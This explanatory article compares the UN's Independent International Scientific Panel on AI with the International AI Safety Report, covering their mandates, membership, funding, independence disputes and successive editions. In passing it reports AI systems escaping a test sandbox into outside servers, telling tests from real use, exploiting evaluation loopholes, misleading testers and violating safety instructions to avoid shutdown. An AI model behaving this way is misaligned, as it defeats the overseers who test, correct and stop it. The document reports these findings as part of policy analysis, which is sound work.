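# International scientific assessments of AI risk: a UN panel, a separate body, and what they should cover

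## What is an international scientific assessment of AI risk, and who produces one?

An international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report in which appointed experts review existing research on behalf of governments. The experts set out what researchers know, where they disagree and what nobody has yet established. The aim is to give governments a common starting point for debating what to do.

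Two assessments of this kind exist for AI. The older is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which a group of governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The newer comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Although the two institutions are separate, two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel.

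The idea of an international scientific assessment comes from other fields. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for international progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee cooperation. They expect AI to be harder because its effects are more difficult to measure and predict than those of climate change, national strategic interests play a larger role, and private companies hold much of the important data.

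### How an assessment differs from research, testing and regulation

The UN General Assembly established the UN panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. The resolution gives the panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes itself as a synthesis of current evidence, and neither mandate calls for new experiments.

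For example, the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. That figure came from research, and the panel's contribution was to judge that governments ought to know about it and to add that the systems remain unreliable and still have trouble with complex, multi-step projects.

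An assessment differs from a model test, in which a company or government laboratory examines one system, often before release, to find out what it can do. An assessment draws on the results of many such tests and can also cover how far those results should be trusted. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. A single test result would not have supported this general conclusion about testing.

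An assessment is also not a form of regulation. The panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments can choose whether to legislate in response to a finding.

One incident in 2026 involved several of these activities in turn. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its AI models, one of them unreleased, had escaped the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking ability. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the models then entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. In September, the UN panel examined the breach in its first thematic brief, a short report on a single subject, alongside wider research on AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) whose goals depart from what their developers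 intended.

The United Nations brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The panel separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. In this respect the brief did what an assessment is meant to do, which is to show where the evidence ends and not guess at the rest. However, an event only two months old leaves little published research to review, so a brief of this kind is arguably closer to an inquiry than an annual report is.

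### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

Both bodies inform government decisions without telling governments what to decide. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes this restriction as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, the panel writes that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. That finding can help a minister decide whether to let a hospital or a power company use such systems. The panel would have broken the restriction if it had added that governments should therefore license these systems. Bengio and colleagues also make no specific policy recommendations.

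International assessments avoid prescribing solutions partly for self-protection. Pouget and colleagues argue that an assessment that prescribes them risks its scientific credibility and gets caught up in global politics. Experts who do not write for governments have more freedom to make recommendations. On 10 November 2026, a group convened by Stanford University and led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published the third report of AI100, a study that appears every five years. The report calls for treating the direction of AI as a collective decision rather than as fate, which Infobae describes as its most political recommendation. AI100 reviews much of the same research as the two international reports, but no government commissioned it.

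The line between assessment and advice is blurry in practice. The UN panel's executive summary says that concrete steps exist to close the gaps it describes, and that each requires sustained investment in the capacity of UN member states. This is hard to read as anything but mild advice. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, raises the more basic objection that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions, despite the panel's "non-political" mandate. This seems right about the choice of topics, but the restriction on giving advice still matters because two governments with opposite policies can both use a finding about how often safeguards fail, but not an instruction.

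Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both say governments need this kind of help because they face an "evidence dilemma," in which AI changes faster than researchers can gather solid evidence about its risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In its executive summary, the UN panel stresses the second danger, that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. The UN version therefore gives governments slightly more reason to act early.

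### Advanced AI and AI as a whole

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term "AI" broadly, for machine systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes recommendation algorithms, such as the one that picks the next video on a social media feed, and facial recognition systems, such as those used at borders. Pouget and colleagues cite both as examples of tools that already have large effects on societies but fall outside a report on advanced AI.

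Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, those that can do many kinds of task. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI agents that can take a programming assignment, write the software, run it and correct their own mistakes. AlphaFold is not advanced AI in this sense because it was built specifically to predict protein structures, even though it has predicted more than 200 million of them and over 3 million researchers now use the results.

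The Safety Report is also narrower in the risks it covers. Its 2026 edition concentrates on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The UN panel has a wider remit that includes benefits as well as harms, but only outside the military domain. The two bodies' work overlaps more in practice than their mandates suggest, because the UN panel's first report names general-purpose systems as its main topic.

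### How the two assessments came about

Governments had already tried something similar through the Global Partnership on AI, which researched a range of AI issues and by 2024 had 28 countries and the European Union as members. According to Pouget and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created the urgency for a dedicated report on advanced systems. The British government commissioned one at Bletchley with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and gave it an initial mandate of one year.

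The UN took longer to set up its panel. A temporary advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel, and member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The compact's text, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, called for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" but left the terms of reference to later negotiations, which took eleven months. The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report four months later. They called it preliminary because they had so little time.

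In a press release, the United Nations (2026) presented the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". The first Safety Report had appeared about eighteen months earlier, so the UN's claim holds only if "global" means a mandate from the whole UN membership, or if an assessment has to cover opportunities as well as risks. A comprehensive report is to follow in 2027 and will inform the second Global Dialogue, at which governments discuss how to govern AI. According to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page, that meeting will take place in New York in May 2027.

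| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley summit commission a report on advanced AI | Pouget and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Interim version of the report, presented at the Seoul summit | Pouget and colleagues |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly |
| January 2025 | First Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues |
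| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 establishes the UN panel | UN General Assembly |
| February 2026 | Second Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues |
| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's 40 members | United Nations |
| July 2026 | The UN panel's preliminary report | United Nations |
| September 2026 | The UN panel's first thematic brief | United Nations |
| 2027 | The UN panel's first full report due | United Nations |

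The Safety Report team has also published between its annual editions. In October 2025, it released a "Key Update" on advances in AI capabilities, according to an encyclopedia article, *International AI Safety Report*.

Since October 2026 the UN has turned towards what governments should do with the evidence. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres asking member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within the next year. The call issued by the close of the summit was more modest, asking states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

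This sort of risk management is separate from scientific assessment, though it would depend on it. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, so that different national approaches could work together. He appears to have meant the assessments countries make of AI systems and their risks, not a third international report.

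### The other organisations, and the dispute

Three more organisations are candidates to host an assessment, which means supplying its staff, money and mandate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had 38 mostly wealthy member countries at the time of the 2024 proposals, publishes yearly expert reports on the world economy. It also keeps a catalogue of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which includes *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024 and since renamed, links government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation, coordinates national and international scientific bodies and brings together scientific experts for the UN.

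The dispute is about who should write these assessments, what they should cover, how often they should appear, and how much say governments should have. The answers depend on each other. If every government takes part in the drafting, more of them are likely to accept the result, but the work slows down and the findings may soften. A broad report addresses the concerns of countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, but it leaves less room for technical depth on the most capable systems. Pouget and colleagues would split the job between a broad UN report, written with governments over several years, and a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. A later proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have given the UN panel its own working group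 on the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The United States has a more basic objection. Its representative, quoted in the Inquirer, refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, and questioned how the UN chose the panel's members.

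## How does the UN panel work?

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The four-page resolution sets out who may sit on the UN panel, what the members must publish and where they present it. It contains almost nothing on how they should choose evidence or resolve disagreements, so the members have had to work that out.

### What resolution 79/325 requires

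The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their government or employer. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires them to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and lets them add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Read strictly, the resolution places these briefs inside the annual report, but the members have read it more loosely and published their first brief separately in September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

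The members elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They can also elect up to three vice-chairs, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Governments have two formal opportunities to respond to the panel: when the co-chairs update the General Assembly, up to twice a year, and when the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. The resolution does not provide for delegates to amend or approve the report.

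The Secretary-General chooses the candidates and the General Assembly appoints them. He must publish an open call with criteria, then recommend 40 people for their expertise in AI and related fields, with a balance of regions and of men and women. He must also give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, but employees of governments and AI companies can. The affiliation limit applies to each organisation separately, so it would not stop five technology companies from having two members each.

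Candidates must disclose every conflict of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members appointed by the Assembly must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, though it does require voluntary contributions to the panel to be public. It also does not say whether members should stay out of drafting on subjects where they have a conflict, or who decides whether a conflict is serious.

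The panel's future is also less secure than its members' three-year terms suggest. Those terms run until early 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. That review is scheduled for 2027, the year of the panel's first full report. Governments could therefore end the panel, although they have no power to edit its findings.

### What changed between the first draft and adoption

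Governments were working from a first draft by May 2025, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative submitted comments. The Initiative supported open nominations and suggested that the Secretary-General assemble a slate of candidates, and the adopted text provides for both. The Initiative also proposed four standing working groups, but the adopted text leaves working groups to the panel's discretion.

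Its most demanding request was that the central committee consist of experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". The adopted resolution instead requires disclosure, a much weaker condition that a candidate who works for an AI company can meet by declaring the job. There is still a reasonable case for it, because many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and in countries where the state runs the universities, a ban on government ties could exclude most academics.

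The third revision, dated 24 June 2025, kept military AI out of the resolution, and the fourth, dated 17 July, extended this exclusion to the panel's own activities.

The hardest argument was about what role governments should have. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to be able to guide the panel on administration and governance, and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The result is closer to what the wealthier countries wanted. Governments give the panel no formal guidance, and the Secretary-General has to consider their nominees but does not have to choose them. Oweke negotiated for one side, but this account fits the text the Assembly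 adopted.

Governments agreed much more widely that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. They also wanted the UN to supply logistics and administration without shaping the panel's procedures or the content of its reports, because UN agencies have interests of their own. Oweke writes that the agencies compete for mandates and donor money, and sometimes lobby governments or interpret procedure to their own advantage.

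Negotiators could not agree on detailed working principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency". The equivalent panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of member governments that decides the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decision-making. The UN panel has no such plenary, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write the rules and apply them. This gives the scientists more freedom than their counterparts in other fields, but they cannot point to a rule from governments when somebody questions how the panel handled a conflict of interest or a disputed finding.

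### How the UN chose the 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications, about 65 for every place, from over 140 countries. It assessed candidates first on their expertise and then on the other criteria in the resolution, but it does not explain in its FAQ how it weighed the criteria against each other.

Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of 40 nominees in early February 2026, and the General Assembly voted to appoint all of them, 19 women and 21 men, later that month. Euronews (2026) quotes him as saying that the panel would let every member state "engage on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity. The membership fits that aim. The members come from 37 countries, and eight are from African countries. No country has more than two members, and only China, Germany and the United States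 have two, even though most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

Counting members by nationality understates the presence of American companies, however. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies Joëlle Barral, a French member, as a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian member, as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page also lists "government/international organization" among the members' backgrounds, a category missing from the equivalent answer in the UN's FAQ.

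Panel members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing on the nominees. If that is right, the lack of pay probably favours people whose employers can spare them for weeks at a time, and large companies are among the employers best able to do so.

### From first meeting to preliminary report

At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) reported in April that the panel was still preparing for its first in-person meeting. By publication, the members had held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online, at a rate of three to four a week.

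Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, says that several members of its community also contributed to the report. The resolution allows this kind of informal outside consultation. The panel says the preliminary report would prepare for wider consultation with external experts, so most of the outside scrutiny was to come after publication.

Governments were briefed on the panel's work at an informal General Assembly meeting on 19 June, twelve days before the report's release (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). But the UN states in its FAQ that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In its disclaimer, the panel states that it had full discretion over the report's content and that the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

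Guterres introduced the report on 1 July, with both co-chairs joining by video. It had to be ready for the Global Dialogue, which was to open in Geneva five days later. The UN's FAQ had described the report as the panel's first annual report, but it was published as a preliminary one.

The report shows signs of haste. Its reference list has 386 entries, and at least six works appear twice. These duplicates suggest that the report was published without the checking that a slower assessment gets, though they do not make any finding wrong. Oweke makes the same point about the design as a whole. The climate panel takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, and the biodiversity panel takes about three. Governments complain about the wait, but reviewers use the time to go through successive drafts. Oweke says that thematic briefs get even less scientific scrutiny than the UN panel's annual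 report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the report's contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It calls their agreement broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Not requiring full agreement is sensible for 40 people from many disciplines who had four months. If each member could have blocked a finding, the report would probably have been late or very short.

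The drawback is that readers cannot tell which findings some members doubted. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that this falls short of the panel's mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. They also ask how the members settle the content when there is no consensus. The criticism seems fair. The members could have marked the contested findings without naming who contested them, which would help governments decide how much weight to give a warning.

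### What the preliminary report found

The report has seven domains:

- the science of AI, recent progress and where it may lead
- uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, the environment and wider systems
- democracy, human rights and the information people receive
- culture, personal well-being and autonomy, and the protection of children
- how reliable AI is, and how to manage and govern it

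The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, though adoption in the global South lags far behind the North. Development is even more concentrated. By recent estimates, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel reports real benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and automated chemistry laboratories that find new materials more than ten times faster. It also reports harms that are already happening, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, and chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs regardless of accuracy, which has been linked to severe mental health incidents and some deaths. It finds no scientific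 guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel does not expect economic gains to spread automatically, and thinks the outcome for workers depends on investment in skills and labour-market institutions. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

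The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. But Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel's own account of what AI can do relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, and that the panel does not explain how it corrects for this. Without a mandate to run its own tests, the panel can hardly avoid such evidence. It could, however, label each figure with its origin, so that ministers could see which ones came from companies selling AI products.

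### Staff and money

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", drawing on staff from across the UN. According to Oweke, member states were unwilling to give this job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred a working group of the many UN bodies that deal with AI. The result is a mixture in which the office coordinates the secretariat, under its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, and other agencies contribute staff. Besides Gill, the panel names 20 staff, whom the table groups by task.

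| Task | Staff | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and support | 3 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Communications | 3 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN industrial development agency (1), UN Department of Peace Operations (1) |

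The three editing and drafting staff matter most for independence, because whoever helps with the wording can shift the emphasis of a finding. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that they report to the panel on the substance and language of its texts, and to United Nations University only on administrative matters. The panel gives no similar explanation for the nine rapporteurs. Several of them work for agencies with their own AI programmes, such as UNESCO and the ITU, so the competition between agencies that worried the negotiators could influence the text through them, though nobody has shown that it has. The UN says the secretariat provides support when the panel asks for it and does not direct the scientific work.

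The panel needed more than existing resources. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group that eBay's founder set up, for financial and in-kind contributions, and says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. This dependence is striking for a body that the whole UN membership created, and it makes the terms of the gifts important. Tucker and colleagues point out that the published list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the budget the Omidyar fund covered.

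The resolution requires contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors arguably satisfies this, but full transparency would normally include the amounts, which the UN could publish without changing the rules.

### The dispute over independence

The members' one firm protection against pressure is that they are UN experts on mission and have each promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. UN regulations on conduct and accountability also apply to them.

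A promise of this kind covers instructions, but not the less direct ways a job or grant can affect what someone thinks is important. The United Nations blurred this distinction when it told the press that members serve "independent of any government, company or institution". Four members work for large technology companies, so the statement is accurate only in the sense that their employers may not tell them what to write.

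It is hard to infer much from a speaker's affiliation. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, Barral was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, a journalist, also criticised all-or-nothing talk about AI risk at the event, and Bengio, who has warned repeatedly about catastrophic harm, asked for "a global rational discussion" instead of shouting. Barral may not, therefore, have been playing down the dangers of her company's product, as a sceptic might suspect of an executive.

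The dispute turned to donors four days later, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that the panel has assessed. According to the headline, the newspaper's reporting prompted the UN to acknowledge "conflicts" of interest.

The resolution requires members to declare conflicts of interest, so the UN expects some to exist, and confirming that a member has declared one is routine. Conceding that a member concealed a conflict, or that one affected a finding, would be far more serious. The single word in the headline doesn't show which of these the UN acknowledged. The UN's general defence, in its FAQ, is that having members disclose conflicts and serve in a personal capacity helps to keep the panel's advice impartial.

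It is on the record that members have commercial employers, that the panel depends on donors, and that one of the four named donors is private. Ahmed also reports ties to the companies' funders. The inference that these relationships changed what the panel wrote is so far weak. Tucker and colleagues, who had complained about the missing information in July, said that the gaps are "not evidence of capture". McNeil likewise writes only that the panel's claims to independence need further substantiation.

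The subject of the panel's first brief is some evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that the panel protects OpenAI's investors. The brief examined a failure at OpenAI, and Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions" about how developers currently train AI agents. The evidence is not conclusive, because donors can also influence which topics a panel takes up, and a donor may just as easily want a risk to get more attention as less.

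The UN could clear up much of this by publishing the panel members' declarations of interest. It should already hold all 40, because candidates had to submit them with their nominations. Governments and journalists could then check a member's interests against the sections that the member helped to write, though this would not prove that the panel is impartial.

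## How does the International AI Safety Report work?

Unlike the UN panel, the Safety Report has had published rules for settling disagreements over its text since early 2024. Under these rules, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides what the report covers, who writes it and how the final version reads. Governments can advise him but cannot overrule him.

### The mandate and the rules

Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report, and Britain, as host, asked Bengio to deliver it. Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules. They require each report to say where experts agree, to explain where and why they disagree, and to make no policy recommendations. Reports must also be transparent about their contributors' interests. The process should be public, "subject to any government confidentiality and security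 classification issues".

Under the report's rules, governments nominate advisers and the chair appoints the writers. This gives governments a smaller role than Bengio described in a UK government press release about the new advisory panel, where he said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing".

The rules on roles and disputes formally cover only the first report, in its interim and full versions. The UK government said they should be reviewed and updated before any further report. Its web page on the *International AI Safety Report* records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but, up to that October, no new rules. The 2026 edition followed much the same process, so the old rules probably still apply by custom. But a government could challenge the chair's authority over a later edition on the grounds that the rules don't formally cover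 it.

### From first draft to publication

The steps below combine the 2024 rules with the account that Bengio and colleagues give of the 2026 edition.

1. The chair sets the scope, with advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international bodies nominate.
2. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat, which runs the project, handles recruitment and can suggest names.
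3. The writers draft their chapters, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
4. The writers merge the chapters into one draft. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations comment on it.
5. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers accept the comments they consider appropriate.
6. The chair and the secretariat look for agreement among panel members. If they cannot find it, the chair decides.
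7. The panel sees a near-final version. Any member who still disagrees can have that view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The 2026 writing team had more than 30 members and was led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computer science institute. The senior advisers hold very different views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has often warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such forecasts.

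The panel mixes academics, officials and a few people from business. For the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Germany nominated a professor, the United States an official of its Department of Commerce, and Japan an executive of Sony. The UN nominated Amandeep Singh Gill, who now heads the secretariat of the UN panel. Some members answer to a minister in their day jobs, which is a good reason to limit them to advice. According to the UK's list of the report's panel members, their role also includes promoting the findings in their own countries, which is awkward for a member who has put a disagreement on record.

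Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft of the 2026 edition. At least five of the reviewing organisations, among them SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ a member of the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the draft received less independent checking than the length of the reviewer list suggests.

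The secretariat has 14 named staff, nine from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and five from Mila. It handles administration and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. This raises the same worry as the UN panel's drafting staff. The main protection is the chair's control over the wording. Bengio wrote in the first two publications that the British government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

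Government ministers write the report's forewords. They came from Britain and South Korea in 2024, Britain and France in 2025, and Britain and India in 2026. In 2025 the British and French ministers wrote that there would be no adoption of AI without safety, a political claim that the scientists would not have made under their rules. Putting such statements in a signed foreword seems a sensible way to let governments express their views while keeping those views out of the findings.

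### What a government nominee can change

A nominee can influence the scope at the start, comment on the draft, and dissent at the end. Only one dissent has been published. The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), includes two notes from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland in a section called "Differing views". He was the only one of the 32 panel members to appear there.

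In his first note, Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as not predetermined, but thought the language could still leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In his second note, he asked for later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and to consider the range of regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions. He also called the lack of discussion of human rights assessments a significant omission.

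Seoighe, one government's nominee, thought the tone of the interim report was too gloomy. Seoighe could make sure that a minister reading the report would know about this objection, but could not stop publication or oblige Bengio to rewrite anything.

His requests had mixed results. The January 2025 edition has a section on the manipulation of public opinion, as the interim report did, but its contents list shows no section on education or human rights assessments. The 2026 edition moved further from what he wanted, because Bengio and colleagues left broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments, including the UN panel's. His request about regulation was hard to meet because the rules forbid policy recommendations. But a report can describe regulations without recommending any, and the 2026 edition notes that a few jurisdictions are making some safety practices legally required.

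Seoighe stayed on the panel for the January 2025 edition, which lists no "Differing views" section in its contents. The members may have been satisfied, or may not have thought another note worth writing.

The right to a printed dissent is still valuable. A dissent takes up only a few lines, cannot delay the report, and shows readers disagreement that the UN panel's "broad consensus" conceals. The main weakness is that only the nominees have this right. The contributors to the first full report wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but the rules give writers and senior advisers no equivalent way to put their names to a disagreement.

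### The editions compared

The team has produced an interim report, two full reports and two shorter Key Updates.

| Publication | Who nominated the panel | Contributors | Questions covered | Sources and outside input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 countries, EU, UN | 75 experts | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks, and technical ways to reduce them | Published research, including preprints and company papers; no company reviewers |
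| First full report, January 2025 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 96 experts | The same, with more on open-weight models, which anyone can download | Existing research; companies and civil society organisations as reviewers |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 18 writers, plus advisers | New capabilities and what they mean for several risks | Existing research, including company papers |
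| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Over 30 countries and organisations | 69 named authors | Technical safeguards and risk management | Existing research |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | Over 100 experts | Capabilities, "emerging risks" and ways to manage them | Existing research, with new forecasts and scenarios; companies and civil society organisations as reviewers |

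The rules do not require peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before a journal publishes it. AI researchers often post results months before a journal could publish them, so requiring it would have excluded much of the recent evidence. The interim report instead set out criteria for high-quality sources, which should make an original contribution, engage with earlier work, answer possible objections in good faith, describe their methods and their limits, and have been influential among scientists. The last criterion suits such a young field poorly, because good new papers have not had time to become influential.

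Bengio also put an asterisk in the interim report's reference list beside each work that an AI company published and each preprint with at least half its authors working for one. Similar labels would help readers of the UN panel's report.

### Why the team added updates

The first full report was out of date on an important point before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that AI had become more capable since the writing ended. He admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach.

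The Key Updates were introduced because AI is moving too quickly for a yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks, as the foreword to the first update explains (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). It reported that the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown within a year from 18 minutes of human work to over two hours.

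Bengio and colleagues also covered what these gains meant for risk. Several developers had released their latest models with extra safeguards against misuse of knowledge about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few laboratory studies had found that some models recognised when they were being tested and gave answers that misled the testers. Bengio and colleagues were cautious about how far these results applied outside the laboratory. They also found little change so far in overall employment and wages.

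The team published the second update on 25 November, less than six weeks after the first, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio and 68 co-authors (2025) examined safeguards and risk management. They found that governments and international organisations had set up only a few governance frameworks for general-purpose AI, mostly concerned with transparency and risk assessment.

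More than eight months passed between the first full report and the first update, partly because the team spent February to July planning the next edition. Two updates and a full report then came out within 16 weeks. An update in the spring of 2025 would probably have helped governments more than the one in November, which came less than three months before the next full report.

The updates also seem to go through lighter review. The first update's acknowledgements list five individuals for comments and support, whereas 33 companies and civil society organisations reviewed the January 2025 report. The Expert Advisory Panel still gave technical feedback on the update. Lighter review looks like a reasonable trade-off for faster publication, provided that the next full report corrects any mistakes.

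### What the 2026 edition changed

The biggest change was the narrower focus on emerging risks. The team dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. The report still covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs, and it adds a section on risks to human autonomy. Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower focus in his foreword: careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and a narrower report fits better alongside the UN panel's.

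The choice had a drawback that Bengio seems to recognise. Market concentration was among the subjects that lost their own section, yet in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch, he worried that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power.

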